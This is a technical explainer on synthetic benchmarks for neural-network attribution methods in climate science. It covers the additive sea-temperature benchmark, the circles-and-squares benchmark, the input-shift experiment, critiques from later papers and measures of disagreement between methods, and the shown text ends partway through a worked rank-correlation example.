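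A million months is about 83,000 years, whereas a 150-year observational record has only 1,800 months.

### The known function

The output for each map is a sum of 458 terms, one per grid point:

F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Mamalakis and colleagues mention sines and squares as possible terms, but chose piecewise linear functions to avoid committing to one type of curve. A piecewise linear function consists of straight segments that meet at break points. ReLU, for example, has one break point. With enough break points, a piecewise linear function can closely follow any continuous curve.

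Each term in the benchmark has five break points and therefore six segments, each with its own slope. One break point is always at zero, and Cᵢ(0) = 0 for every grid point. The other four are at random quantiles of the grid point's values, such as the temperature that the grid point is below in 23% of the maps.

An invented example shows how such a term works:

| Range of xᵢ | Slope |
|---|---|
| below −1 | 0.9 |
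| −1 to −0.4 | 0.5 |
| −0.4 to 0 | −0.2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 to 1.2 | −0.4 |
| above 1.2 | 1.0 |

To find Cᵢ(1.5), start at zero and add up slope times distance for each segment on the way:

Cᵢ(1.5) = 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.7 + 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.32

The same calculation gives Cᵢ(−1.5) = −0.67. Warm water at this grid point therefore raises the output by 0.32, while equally cold water lowers it by about twice as much. Input×Gradient would return 1.5 for the warm case because it uses only the local slope of 1.0.

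The researchers drew six whole maps of slopes, one for each segment, from the same distribution as the temperature maps, so neighbouring grid points have similar slopes. Drawing the slopes separately for each grid point would have given neighbouring patches of ocean unrelated effects. In the map for the warmest segment, the slopes are positive over most of the northern Pacific and the Indian Ocean and negative over the eastern tropical Pacific. Some terms are almost straight by chance, but the researchers' simulations showed that this becomes less likely with more break points.

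### Why each term is the true attribution

In an additively separable function, an input's contribution is the change in its own term between the baseline and the actual value, whatever the other inputs are. For a baseline of zero, this is

Cᵢ(xᵢ) − Cᵢ(0) = Cᵢ(xᵢ)

Each term is therefore the true attribution of its grid point, and the 458 attributions add up to the output itself.

The condition Cᵢ(0) = 0 ensures that an average ocean produces an average regional climate. It also makes the terms unique. Without it, adding 5 to the term for a point in the Pacific and subtracting 5 from the term for a point in the Atlantic would leave F unchanged. If each term were treated as an attribution, this would move 5 units of attribution from the Atlantic to the Pacific.

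### Training the network

The network is fully connected, with six hidden layers of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 16 ReLU neurons. Mamalakis and colleagues trained it on the first 900,000 maps to minimise the mean squared error, and kept the last 100,000 for testing. They claim only that the network is accurate enough for a fair test, not that its design is the best for the problem.

On the test maps, the network explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the output (R²), so its typical error was about a tenth of the output's standard deviation. A linear regression on the same data explained only 65%, so the formula is far from linear, although a linear approximation still captures much of it.

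The network's structure differs from the formula's. The formula has 458 × 5 = 2,290 break points, while the network has only 1,008 hidden neurons, too few to have one for each break point. Every neuron in the first layer also takes all 458 grid points as input, so the network has to approximate a sum of separate terms with neurons that mix them together.

### One map in detail

For test sample 979,476, the formula gives an output of 0.0660 and the network predicts 0.0802. The true attribution is positive over the eastern tropical Pacific, the southern Pacific and the southeastern Indian Ocean. It is negative over the Atlantic, mainly in the tropics.

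Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients both reproduce this pattern, with a pattern correlation of about 0.8. LRP-z and Occlusion-1 score about 0.82. (Input×Gradient and LRP-z are the same method in a ReLU network, so the four names stand for three different calculations.)

The Gradient map looks almost like the reverse of the true attribution in the main regions. It is negative over the eastern tropical and southern Pacific and positive over the tropical Atlantic. Its correlation with the true attribution over the whole map is −0.08, and SmoothGrad's is −0.10. Both maps may still be right about the slopes, because we would expect a negative slope and a positive contribution where the water is colder than normal and warming lowers the output.

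LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor produce similar maps with no negative values, as expected for a positive prediction. The more serious error is that the LRP-α1β0 map shows the Atlantic raising the output, when it lowers it. A scientist reading this map would conclude that the state of the Atlantic contributed to the high prediction.

Mamalakis and colleagues compared these two maps with the absolute value of the true attribution, since neither map can show both signs, and found a correlation of about 0.58. This figure is not directly comparable with the 0.8 of the other methods, because it ignores errors of sign. For example, if the true attributions at three points are 4, −2 and 0, a map with values of 2, 1 and 0 has a correlation of 1 with their absolute values but only 0.65 with the attributions themselves.

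A second sample, number 995,903, has an output of −0.1474, and the network predicts −0.1383. Deep Taylor is undefined for negative predictions, so it returns nothing for this sample. LRP-α1β0 returns only negative values and zeros, and again highlights important regions whether they raise or lower the output.

### Scores over all test maps

The researchers repeated the comparison for all 100,000 test maps. The table gives the pattern correlations for the two samples and the averages over the test set.

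| Method | Sample 979,476 | Sample 995,903 | Average over test maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.08 | 0.03 | about 0 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.10 | 0.07 | about 0 |
| Input×Gradient | about 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.85 | about 0.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | about 0.8 | 0.8 to 0.85 | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion-1 | 0.82 | 0.8 to 0.85 | about 0.8 |
| LRP-z | 0.82 | 0.8 to 0.85 | about 0.8 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 0.58 (absolute values) | one sign only | below LRP-z |
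| Deep Taylor | 0.58 (absolute values) | undefined | |
| Input×Gradient on the linear regression | | | about 0.55 |

Mamalakis and colleagues compared LRP-α1β0 with the true attribution in two ways over the whole test set. In one comparison, they set negative values in the true attribution to zero, which would suit a method that shows only helpful inputs. In the other, they used the absolute values, which would suit a method that shows all important inputs without their signs. When the prediction was negative, they reversed the sign of the correlation, because the whole map is then negative. The absolute values gave systematically higher correlations, so the method behaves more like an unsigned map of importance than a map of helpful inputs.

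They conclude that the mixing of signs occurs in all the test samples. Their evidence, a pair of histograms, shows that the mixing is widespread but not that it affects every map. Still, the conclusion fits what one would expect from the rule.

The tie between Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients is more surprising. Integrated Gradients would be exact if applied to the formula itself, while Input×Gradient is generally wrong when a break point lies between zero and the input. If the four break points away from zero fall independently at random quantiles, about 60% of inputs have at least one between them and zero. The two methods should therefore perform differently on a network that had learned every bend in the formula. They may tie because the trained network is smoother than the formula, so its slopes change less between zero and the input.

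### Scoring Gradient against the right answer

Gradient and SmoothGrad scored near zero because both return slopes, which were scored against contributions, so the scores don't show that the methods failed. Mamalakis and colleagues say the two methods may be suitable for estimating sensitivity, and they use the result to warn that sensitivity differs from attribution.

One could have predicted an average correlation near zero without training a network. For a linear formula with slopes βᵢ, the true attribution is βᵢxᵢ. Reversing the sign of every temperature on the map reverses every attribution but leaves the slopes unchanged, so if one map gives a correlation of r between slopes and attributions, its opposite gives −r. Opposite maps are equally likely in this dataset, so the average would be exactly zero even for a perfect method applied to a perfect network. The benchmark's terms are not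 linear, so the cancellation is not exact, but an average near zero is still unsurprising.

The dataset also makes a fairer test possible. The true slope at grid point i is the slope of the segment that contains xᵢ, which is 1.0 in the invented example above. The researchers drew these slopes themselves, and the public release of the data, Colorado State University's *CSU Synthetic Attribution Benchmark Dataset*, includes all six slopes for every grid point. Its list of variables does not include the break points, but anyone can recover them by plotting the true attributions at one grid point against the temperatures there, because the million points trace out the whole term.

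Mamalakis and colleagues did not report a comparison between the Gradient maps and the true slopes. In *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025) returned to this kind of benchmark and again compared Gradient with the true attribution, as a sanity check for the other methods.

Comparing the network's slopes with the true slopes would test something that R² does not, because two functions can have almost the same values but very different slopes. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(100x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but its slope by up to 1. A network could therefore predict the output almost perfectly while its sensitivity maps, though correct about the network, were badly wrong about the formula.

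### The known function and the trained network

In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) object to such benchmarks because the trained network differs from the formula. They argue that a true explanation for a deep network can only be approximate and may not match how the network reaches its decisions. An exact explanation would require either perfect knowledge of how the network processes information or a carefully engineered network, and researchers usually have neither. They add that each attribution method rests on a different mathematical idea and so would imply a different true explanation.

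Mamalakis and colleagues accept the first point in part. They consider the comparison fair only if the network approximates the formula very closely, so they generated a million maps. They acknowledge that some discrepancy will always remain. Krell and colleagues, who include two of the three original researchers, call the match between formula and network the "critical assumption" of the benchmark. They also note that the network can do poorly on individual maps even when the overall R² is high. For sample 979,476, for example, the prediction is 22% too high.

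The scores suggest that the network matches the formula less closely than its R² of 99% implies. Integrated Gradients and Occlusion-1 would both have scored 1, or very nearly, if the network had learned the formula exactly. Their scores of about 0.8 therefore mostly reflect differences between the network and the formula. Such differences can arise because correlated inputs let a network shift credit between grid points with little effect on its predictions. Mamalakis and colleagues describe a correlation of 0.8 as very high agreement, but it means that the attribution map, suitably rescaled, accounts for only 64% of the spatial variance in the true attribution, far below the 99% of output variance that the network explains.

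The pattern correlation measures the quality of the model and the quality of the attribution method together, and the linear regression is a clear example. Input×Gradient is exact for a linear model with a zero baseline, so its maps explain the regression perfectly. Their pattern correlation still averages only about 0.55, because the regression approximates the formula poorly.

This limits how well the benchmark can measure a method's absolute quality, but comparisons between methods are safer because all eight explained the same network, so its errors affect them all. A gap of 0.02 still means little, since a method's own errors could happen to offset the network's. The sign errors of LRP-α1β0 are much larger and follow from the rule itself.

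Bommer and colleagues' second point is weaker here than it would be for most networks, because Integrated Gradients, exact SHAP and Occlusion-1 all give the same attributions for an additive formula. The trained network may not be perfectly additive, so the three methods could still differ slightly on it.

It would also be possible to engineer a network of the kind Bommer and colleagues have in mind. Any piecewise linear term with these five break points is a weighted sum of six ReLU neurons, three for temperatures above zero and three for those below. For a positive xᵢ, the term in the invented example is

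Cᵢ(xᵢ) = 0.6 · ReLU(xᵢ) − 1.0 · ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) + 1.4 · ReLU(xᵢ − 1.2)

where each weight is the change in slope at that break point. At xᵢ = 1.5 this gives 0.9 − 1.0 + 0.42 = 0.32, as before. A single hidden layer of 458 × 6 = 2,748 neurons with weights set by hand would thus compute the whole formula exactly. Any error in an attribution map would then come from the method alone. Mamalakis and colleagues did not run this test, and it would have a weakness of its own. LRP-α1β0 depends on how a network is wired, and this one would be wired very differently from a network that learned its weights from data.

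### How closely the formula resembles climate

Mamalakis and colleagues acknowledge that an additive function may not represent more complex physical problems, but they consider theirs complex enough to represent climate prediction, for three reasons. First, an average ocean produces an average response. Second, the break point at zero lets warm and cold water have effects of different sizes, in line with earlier studies that found that El Niño and La Niña do not have mirror-image effects on rainfall outside the tropics. Third, the average of the maps that produced the highest 10% of outputs resembled La Niña, and the average for the lowest 10% resembled El Niño. These two states are also important for extremes in the real climate.

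The third reason is weaker than it looks, because almost any formula with spatially coherent slopes would probably respond strongly to El Niño and La Niña. Both involve a large area of ocean that warms or cools together, and the artificial maps share this feature because they are based on observed correlations. Neighbouring slopes are similar, so many terms in that area push the output in the same direction. The direction itself is arbitrary. The researchers drew the slopes at random, without fitting them to the climate of any region, and reversing the sign of every slope would give an equally likely formula in which El Niño produces the highest outputs.

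The formula also has no random component, so the map fully determines the output. Real seasonal climate depends partly on chaotic weather that ocean temperatures cannot predict, so no network could explain 99% of its variance from a map of the ocean. Scientists who apply attribution methods to real forecasts have far fewer examples, and their networks fit much less well than this one.

The largest simplification is the additive form. In this formula, a warm patch in the Pacific has the same effect whether the Indian Ocean is warm or cold. Krell and colleagues call this lack of dependence between grid cells the major drawback of the design. Similar slopes at neighbouring points do not remove the drawback, because each term still depends only on the temperature at its own point. An additive benchmark therefore cannot test how a method divides credit when two regions act jointly. Mamalakis and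 colleagues warn that the four best methods may not do as well when inputs interact or when the network has a different architecture.

### The released dataset and its later use

The Colorado State University release is a single public file of 9.67 gigabytes. According to the documentation, it contains the million temperature maps, the million outputs, the true attribution of every output for a zero baseline, and the slopes. The CC-BY-4.0 licence allows anyone to reuse and adapt the data with credit. Users can train any model on the maps and outputs and compare its attributions with the true ones. If they choose a baseline other than zero, they first have to recalculate the true attributions by subtracting each term's value at the new baseline.

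The code is also public, so researchers can generate new versions. Krell and colleagues did this instead of using the released file. They kept the same type of formula and six hidden layers, but used a grid of 18 by 32 cells with 460 ocean points. They also varied the strength of the correlations and the number of training maps, and trained 360 networks in total.

They used the 2022 scores to choose methods. They kept Input×Gradient to represent the group that had scored about 0.8, and left out LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor because both had problems with signs. They added SHAP, which they describe at one point as already validated in the 2022 paper, although that paper did not test it. They also tried LIME, which explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the network's outputs for altered versions of the input. They dropped LIME after finding practically no agreement between its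 attributions and the true ones, though they note that other researchers have had better results with a variant called Faster-LIME.

The additive framework can be used beyond fully connected networks and the prediction of quantities. Mamalakis and colleagues used it for a classification task with convolutional networks, choosing local terms to suit that type of network.

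## The circles-and-squares benchmark for convolutional networks

The temperature benchmark used a fully connected network, which has no built-in notion of which grid points are neighbours. Many problems in remote sensing require a network to find shapes, such as clouds or weather fronts, wherever they occur in an image. Convolutional networks suit such problems, so Mamalakis and colleagues built a second benchmark around a task that depends on shape. (The same paper also explains a network that counts atmospheric rivers, for which nobody knows the true attribution.)

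### The images and the network

Each image has 65 by 65 pixels, which gives 4,225 inputs. A pixel is 1 if it belongs to a circular or square frame and 0 if it belongs to the background. The frames vary randomly in number, size and position, but they never overlap. The network has to decide which kind of frame covers more pixels.

The network has three convolutional layers, each followed by a max-pooling layer, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Three fully connected layers follow, and the network outputs two probabilities, one that circles cover more area and one that squares do. Mamalakis and colleagues trained the network on 450,000 images and tested it on another 50,000. It classified slightly more than 99% of the test images correctly. They believe that a person judging by eye would do worse, because the two areas are often close.

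### Deriving the true attribution

The known function is the area of the squares minus the area of the circles:

Y = C₁ + C₂ + … + C₄₂₂₅

where Cᵢ is +1 if pixel i belongs to a square, −1 if it belongs to a circle, and 0 otherwise. If Y is positive, the squares cover more area, and if it is negative, the circles do. A blank image has Y = 0 and serves as the baseline, so the researchers take Cᵢ as the true attribution of pixel i. These signs apply when a method explains the network's score for squares. For the circles score, they are reversed.

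Mamalakis and colleagues examine two test images in detail, each with two squares and one circle. In the first, the squares cover 270 pixels and the circle 180, so Y = 90. In the second, the circle covers 342 pixels and the squares 255, so Y = −87. The network classified both correctly. For the first image, a good attribution map should therefore show the squares as positive and the circle as negative, because the circle lowered the network's confidence in its answer.

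### Scores in the example images

The table gives the approximate pattern correlations with the true attribution, together with the researchers' verdicts on two of the three faults they found.

| Method | Pattern correlation | Separates positive from negative | Free of gradient noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-composite | 0.8 to 0.9 | yes | yes |
| LRP-composite with flat rule | about 0.7 | yes | yes |
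| Input×Gradient, LRP-z | 0.5 to 0.6 | yes | no |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5 to 0.6 | yes | no |
| Deep SHAP | 0.5 to 0.6 | yes | no |
| PatternAttribution | about 0.4 | no | yes |
| LRP-α1β0, Deep Taylor | 0.1 to 0.2 | no | yes |

Mamalakis and colleagues also calculated the correlations over many images, but they describe the distribution without showing it. They report that LRP-composite was consistently the best and LRP-α1β0 the worst. The published numbers therefore come from a few example maps and a single network, whereas the averages for the temperature benchmark cover 100,000 maps. The large gaps in the table are probably real, but the paper doesn't show how much the scores vary from image to image.

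LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor scored lowest because they lost the sign of the attribution. Both found all three frames and gave zero to the background, but they marked every frame as positive. This follows from the LRP-α1β0 rule, which passes the sign of the prediction to every input. A map with 1 on every frame pixel and 0 elsewhere would have a correlation of 0.19 with the true attribution in the first image and 0.14 in the second. Both values fall within the reported range of 0.1 to 0.2, so the missing signs are enough to explain the low scores.

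PatternAttribution also gave positive values to the frames that counted against the network's answer. Its score of 0.4 is not evidence that it got some of the signs right, because a map can reach that score without any negative values. For example, a map with 1 on the winning frames and 0.6 on the losing ones would score about 0.4 in both images.

The researchers then asked why the network gave squares such a low probability in the second image. They recommend explaining rejected answers as well as chosen ones in geoscience, because this can reveal more about the network. For this question, the true attribution is positive for the squares and negative for the circle. LRP-composite again came closest. LRP-α1β0 and PatternAttribution gave all three frames negative attributions because the network's score for squares (before conversion into a probability) was negative. Deep Taylor returned nothing.

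### Gradient shattering

Input×Gradient has the right sign on most frame pixels, but its map is noisy. Every input is 1 on a frame and 0 on the background, so multiplying the gradient by the input gives the Gradient map with the background set to 0. Any noise in the gradient on the frames remains.

Mamalakis and colleagues attribute part of this noise to gradient shattering, which Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues identified in *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) while studying why very deep networks are hard to train. In a shallow network, the gradients resemble Brownian motion, in which each value is close to the one before it. As the network gets deeper, they increasingly resemble white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated. A ReLU network computes a function made of many linear pieces, each with its own slopes, and extra layers can divide it into many more pieces. The slopes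 can then jump between one piece and the next even though the output changes little. Balduzzi and colleagues found that gradients shatter much less in residual networks, which have shortcuts that let signals skip layers.

Shattering may not be the main cause, since the network has fewer than ten layers. Max pooling could also make the slopes uneven. In the backward pass, it sends the slope only to the position that had the largest value in each patch, so neighbouring parts of the same frame can receive very different slopes.

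Integrated Gradients scored no better than Input×Gradient, although one might expect averaging gradients to remove the noise. The network's biases may be small, in which case the two methods give nearly the same map.

SmoothGrad averages slopes over noisy copies of the image. Its results were quite different from Gradient's, with mostly negative slopes in the first image and mostly positive ones in the second. The size of the noise may explain this. Its standard deviation was 1, as large as the difference between a frame and the background, so the noisy copies looked nothing like the training images.

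LRP-composite avoids the noise by not using gradients in the convolutional layers. The LRP-α1β0 rule it uses there can still mix signs, but in this task a lower-layer neuron near a square usually has only that square in its receptive field, so it rarely divides relevance between helpful and harmful frames. The flat rule makes the map coarser, which probably explains the lower score of 0.7.

### The shift experiment and zero-valued inputs

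In the original images, background pixels have a value of 0 and a true attribution of 0. A method that multiplies by the input therefore gets these pixels right, whatever the network does with them. In the first image, 3,775 of the 4,225 pixels (89%) are background.

To remove this advantage, Mamalakis and colleagues subtracted 1 from every pixel, so that frame pixels became 0 and background pixels became −1. They adapted an experiment from *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017), which did the same to images of handwritten digits. In geoscience, converting temperatures from kelvin to degrees Celsius also subtracts a constant from every value.

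The network needs a small correction so that its predictions stay the same. If a neuron in the first layer has weights wᵢ and bias b, its new bias is

b* = b + Σ wᵢ

With the shifted inputs, the preactivation is then

Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − 1) + b + Σ wᵢ = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

which is the same as before. Every later layer therefore receives the same numbers, and the prediction doesn't change. The true attribution is also unchanged, provided that the baseline is still a blank image, which now has −1 everywhere.

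An example with a single neuron shows why some maps change anyway. Suppose the neuron has weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, and both inputs are frame pixels with value 1. Before the shift, its preactivation is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and Input×Gradient gives the inputs 2 and −1. After the shift, both inputs are 0 and the bias is 1.5. The preactivation is still 1.5, but it now comes entirely from the bias, and Input×Gradient gives both inputs 0.

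The maps from five methods stayed much the same:

- Gradient and SmoothGrad depend only on the slopes, and changing the biases in this way does not affect them.
- LRP-composite with the flat rule ignores the input values in the lowest layers, and the values in the layers above are the same as before.
- PatternAttribution and Deep SHAP measure inputs against the training data, which shifted along with the image.

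Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and the other LRP rules, including LRP-composite, assigned zero to the bodies of the frames, and most of them highlighted the perimeter instead. The perimeter probably stands out because it borders on background pixels, which now have the value −1. Changing one of those pixels alters the outline of a shape, so that pixel has a nonzero slope. Background pixels far from any frame have slopes near zero, so they receive almost no attribution.

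A scientist looking at one of these maps would conclude that the network ignores the bodies of the frames, although it makes exactly the same predictions as before. Mamalakis and colleagues call this fault "ignorant to zero input". They also trained a new network on the shifted images and saw very similar maps, so the fault does not come from the adjusted biases. Their summary does not count it against Integrated Gradients, because users can choose a baseline other than zero. Kindermans and colleagues found that shifting the digits did not change the method's maps when the baseline was an image filled with the lowest pixel value.

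The same fault in a rainfall network would make attributions depend on the temperature units. Suppose rainfall rises by 0.1 mm for each degree of warming at a grid point where the water is at 300 K, or 26.85 °C. Input×Gradient would attribute 30 mm of rainfall to this point if the inputs were in kelvin, but about 2.7 mm if they were in Celsius. With Celsius inputs, a point at 0 °C would always get an attribution of zero.

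A shift can also differ from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues added a faint picture of checkered boxes to every digit and adjusted the network's biases to compensate, which again left the predictions unchanged. The boxes appeared in the attribution maps from Input×Gradient and from Integrated Gradients with every baseline they tried, but not in those from PatternAttribution. Climate scientists make a similar shift when they use departures from normal instead of raw temperatures, since the two differ by a fixed map of normal temperatures. That map could show through in the attributions when the inputs are raw temperatures.

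### Whether the true attribution is right

Mamalakis and colleagues present the known function as additively separable, like the one in the temperature benchmark, but it does not meet the definition. It is a sum of one term per pixel, and each term depends on more than its own pixel. A frame pixel always has the value 1, so only its neighbours show whether it belongs to a square or a circle. The researchers give this dependence as their reason for using a convolutional network. Because of it, the argument for a unique true attribution no longer holds.

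In an invented example, a shape has three body pixels and one corner pixel. If the corner is present, the shape is a square and each pixel counts +1; otherwise it is a circle and each remaining pixel counts −1. The complete shape has Y = 4, and the benchmark's rule assigns 1 to each pixel. Each body pixel has a Shapley value of 0, because adding it raises Y by 1 if the corner is already there and lowers Y by 1 if it is not, and both cases are equally likely in a random order. The corner therefore gets all 4. Occlusion-1 assigns 7 to the corner and 1 to each body pixel. All three methods would agree if the function were actually separable.

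The total for a whole frame is much less ambiguous. Removing an entire square of 100 pixels always lowers Y by 100, whatever else is in the image. The sign errors of LRP-α1β0 are therefore real, because it gave positive credit to entire frames that counted against the answer. Giving equal credit to every pixel within a frame is a convention, and it affects the gap between LRP-composite and the gradient methods. Because the true attribution is uniform within each frame, the benchmark favors smooth maps. Adding up the attributions in each frame before comparing them would have reduced this effect, but the researchers did not report such a score.

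The trained network may also recognise the shapes in a way that the known function does not describe. For instance, it could work out a solid square's area from its outline alone, because the outline fixes the length of the sides. A solid square of 10 by 10 pixels has 36 pixels on its outline and 64 inside. In an image that contained only this square, a map that highlighted just the outline would have a pattern correlation of about 0.6 with the benchmark's true attribution, even if the map described the network perfectly. The gradient methods scored 0.5 to 0.6. Nobody has shown that this network relies on edges, but the scores alone cannot distinguish a noisy map from a faithful map of a network that does.

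Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) raise the same objection to synthetic benchmarks in general in *AttributionLab*, and also use squares and circles as their example. They point out that a network could identify a square from its whole area, its straight lines or just its corners, and that high accuracy doesn't show which it used. They also designed images with relevant objects both in the centre and near the edge. The network trained on them reached 100% accuracy on its training data but used only the objects near the edge.

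This network has even more freedom because it was trained only to choose between two classes. It has to get the sign of Y right, but not its magnitude. A network that computed the square root of the squares' area minus the square root of the circles' area would classify every image correctly. In the first example image, this would give the squares a total of 16.4 and the circle −13.4, or about 0.061 for each pixel in the squares and −0.074 for each pixel in the circle. The signs match the benchmark, but the magnitudes are no longer equal.

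Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, object that the benchmark checks only whether a pixel's contribution is positive or negative, and not its value. This is partly right. The pattern correlation does penalise uneven values within a frame, but all frame pixels have a true attribution of the same size, so the benchmark cannot test whether a method ranks a strong contribution above a weak one. In their own datasets, different kinds of shape have different weights, such as 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. However, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues assume that a network that predicts the output correctly must have learned these weights, an assumption that Zhang and colleagues reject.

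Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the network's weights by hand. Their main network has 17 layers and decides which colour covers the most pixels in an image. For each target colour, it first computes

C = ReLU(I_R + I_G + I_B − 2)

where each I is 1 if the pixel's red, green or blue value matches the target and 0 if it does not. C is therefore 1 only when all three match. Later layers add up C over the image. Every pixel of a given colour has exactly the same effect on the count, so equal credit is justified by the way the network works.

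Even in this network, the attribution methods disagreed. Deep SHAP highlighted the right pixels but gave some of them positive values and others negative values, even when they were close together and similar in colour. This network learned nothing, so unexpected learned features cannot explain the mixed signs. Some of the noise in Deep SHAP's maps of circles and squares may therefore also come from the method. The colour task is limited, though, because each pixel's colour shows its class and the network never has to recognise a shape.

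### Why the ranking differs from the temperature benchmark

On the temperature benchmark, Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP-z and Occlusion-1 tied for first place at about 0.8. On the circles-and-squares benchmark, the first three score 0.5 to 0.6 and LRP-composite leads. But Mamalakis and colleagues did not test LRP-composite, Deep SHAP or PatternAttribution on the temperature data. LRP-composite would have given the same result as LRP-z there, because it uses LRP-z throughout a network without convolutional layers. The methods tested on both benchmarks rank in the same order, with Input×Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP-z level, and LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor behind them.

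LRP-α1β0 scored 0.58 in one temperature map but only between 0.1 and 0.2 here, largely because the scoring here counts errors of sign, which the earlier scoring ignored.

The lower scores of the gradient methods need another explanation. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that these methods work well for relatively shallow, fully connected networks and less well for deep convolutional ones, but depth can't explain much of the difference in their scores between the two benchmarks. The temperature network has six hidden layers, and this one has three convolutional and three fully connected layers, plus pooling.

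The inputs probably matter more. Ocean temperatures vary smoothly across the map, and the true attribution of each point depends on its temperature. Multiplying by the input therefore reproduces part of the correct pattern, even when the slopes are rough. In the circles-and-squares images, multiplying by the input only erases the background, and the pattern within the frames depends entirely on the slopes.

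## Disagreement among methods when counting atmospheric rivers

An atmospheric river is a long, narrow band of moist air. Most form over tropical oceans and move toward the poles, according to *Application of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Detecting Extreme Weather* (2016). Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to count these rivers and explained its predictions with the same attribution methods they had tested on circles and squares. Nobody knows the true attributions for this task, so the experiment could only show how the methods' attribution maps differ.

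### The network's task

The weather maps come from ClimateNet, a public dataset of daily output from a climate simulation. Experts marked the atmospheric rivers and tropical cyclones on 456 simulated days from 1996 to 2013.

The network receives three quantities at each grid point: the west-to-east wind and the south-to-north wind, both at a height of roughly 1.5 km, and the total water vapour in the column of air. It uses these to classify the map as containing zero, one, or at least two rivers. Since 456 maps are too few to train a deep network, the researchers cut each into six segments, three per hemisphere, producing 2,370 samples from 1996–2010 for training and 366 from 2011–2013 for testing. Each sample has 192 by 192 grid points and therefore 110,592 inputs.

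The network has eight convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and it classified 62% of the 366 test samples correctly. Random guessing among three classes would be right a third of the time. Always choosing the most common class could do considerably better, but Mamalakis and colleagues do not report how common each class is. The task in the 2016 paper was easier because the network only had to detect whether an image contained an atmospheric river. It recognised 93% of the rivers and wrongly detected one in about 11% of the other images. The rivers it missed included weak ones and ones next to rotating storms.

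### Twelve maps of one prediction

Mamalakis and colleagues examine one test sample in detail. The experts had marked two rivers in it, and the network correctly classified it as "two or more". The table describes the maps for the west-to-east wind.

| Method | What the map highlights |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Too noisy to read |
| Input×Gradient, LRP-z, Integrated Gradients | Too noisy to read |
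| LRP-α1β0, Deep Taylor | Mostly the winds of both rivers, with positive values only |
| LRP-composite | The winds of both rivers, more clearly |
| Deep SHAP | The winds of both rivers, more clearly |
| LRP-composite with flat rule | Two patterns close to the marked rivers (all three quantities combined) |
| PatternAttribution | Mainly the winds of one river |
| PatternNet | Every area where the wind value is positive |

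PatternNet, a companion to PatternAttribution, estimates the signal in the input instead of an attribution, so its map shows a different quantity from the other methods' maps.

The researchers blame the noise on gradient shattering, since this network is almost twice as deep as the one for circles and squares. But a map that is hard to read can still be correct. The Gradient map gives the network's slopes exactly, and a network with 110,592 inputs and only 2,370 training samples may respond unevenly from one grid point to the next. If it does, a smooth map would be easier to read but would leave out that unevenness.

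The clear map from Deep SHAP is harder to explain, because the method was about as noisy as Input×Gradient on the circles and squares. The researchers consider it one of the two most insightful methods here, partly because Shapley values have desirable mathematical properties. Those properties belong to exact Shapley values, which Deep SHAP only approximates, and they do not include smoothness. Its benchmark results therefore did not predict its behavior on climate data.

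The researchers then asked why the network gave "zero rivers" a low probability. The gradient-based maps were again unreadable. The other maps showed roughly the same patterns as before with the signs reversed, so the winds that counted as evidence for two or more rivers also counted as evidence against zero.

This is reassuring, but it is not independent confirmation. When a classifier is trained, each example usually pushes the score of the correct class up and the other scores down by the same total amount, so networks tend to learn opposite responses for competing classes. Asking why the network rejected "one river" would have been more informative. Any sign of a river counts against "zero rivers", but only a second river counts against "one river", so this question would have tested whether the network was counting.

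### Why the expert labels cannot settle it

Mamalakis and colleagues decided against scoring each map by how well it matches the rivers that experts marked, because the network may use information from outside the marked areas. For example, jet streams and storms outside the tropics affect where rivers lie and what shape they take. A network could learn to count rivers partly from the storms beside them. A faithful map would then highlight the storms and match the experts' labels less well than an unfaithful map that happened to highlight the rivers.

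The researchers nevertheless conclude from the clearer maps that the network relied on winds associated with the two rivers, and that this may make the network more trustworthy. The conclusion holds only if those maps are accurate, which nobody could check. Caution is also needed because the network is wrong on 38% of samples and will also get some right for poor reasons. Maps for the samples it got wrong would have been a useful comparison. If they looked just as sensible, a sensible map would be little evidence that a prediction can be trusted.

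The case shows that methods can give very different maps of the same prediction on realistic data. The paper illustrates this with one sample and does not measure how often it happens.

### Measuring disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, proposed several ways to measure how far two explanations agree. Some compare only the k inputs with the largest attributions, and others compare all inputs. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) gives formulas for them. For instance, the overlap of the top inputs is

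overlap = (number of inputs in the top k of both maps) / k

Suppose two methods explain a prediction with six inputs. The ranks go by absolute size.

| Input | Map 1 | Rank in map 1 | Map 2 | Rank in map 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| B | −5 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| E | −2 | 5 | −2 | 5 |
| F | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

With k = 3, the measures come out as follows:

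| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the top 3 | A and B are in both lists | 0.67 |
| Sign agreement | Of these, only A has the same sign | 0.33 |
| Rank agreement | Of these, only A has the same rank | 0.33 |
| Rank correlation | All six inputs | 0.83 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 13 of the 15 pairs are in the same order | 0.87 |

The rank correlation uses the difference d between an input's two ranks:

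1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 6 × 6 / (6 × 35) = 0.83

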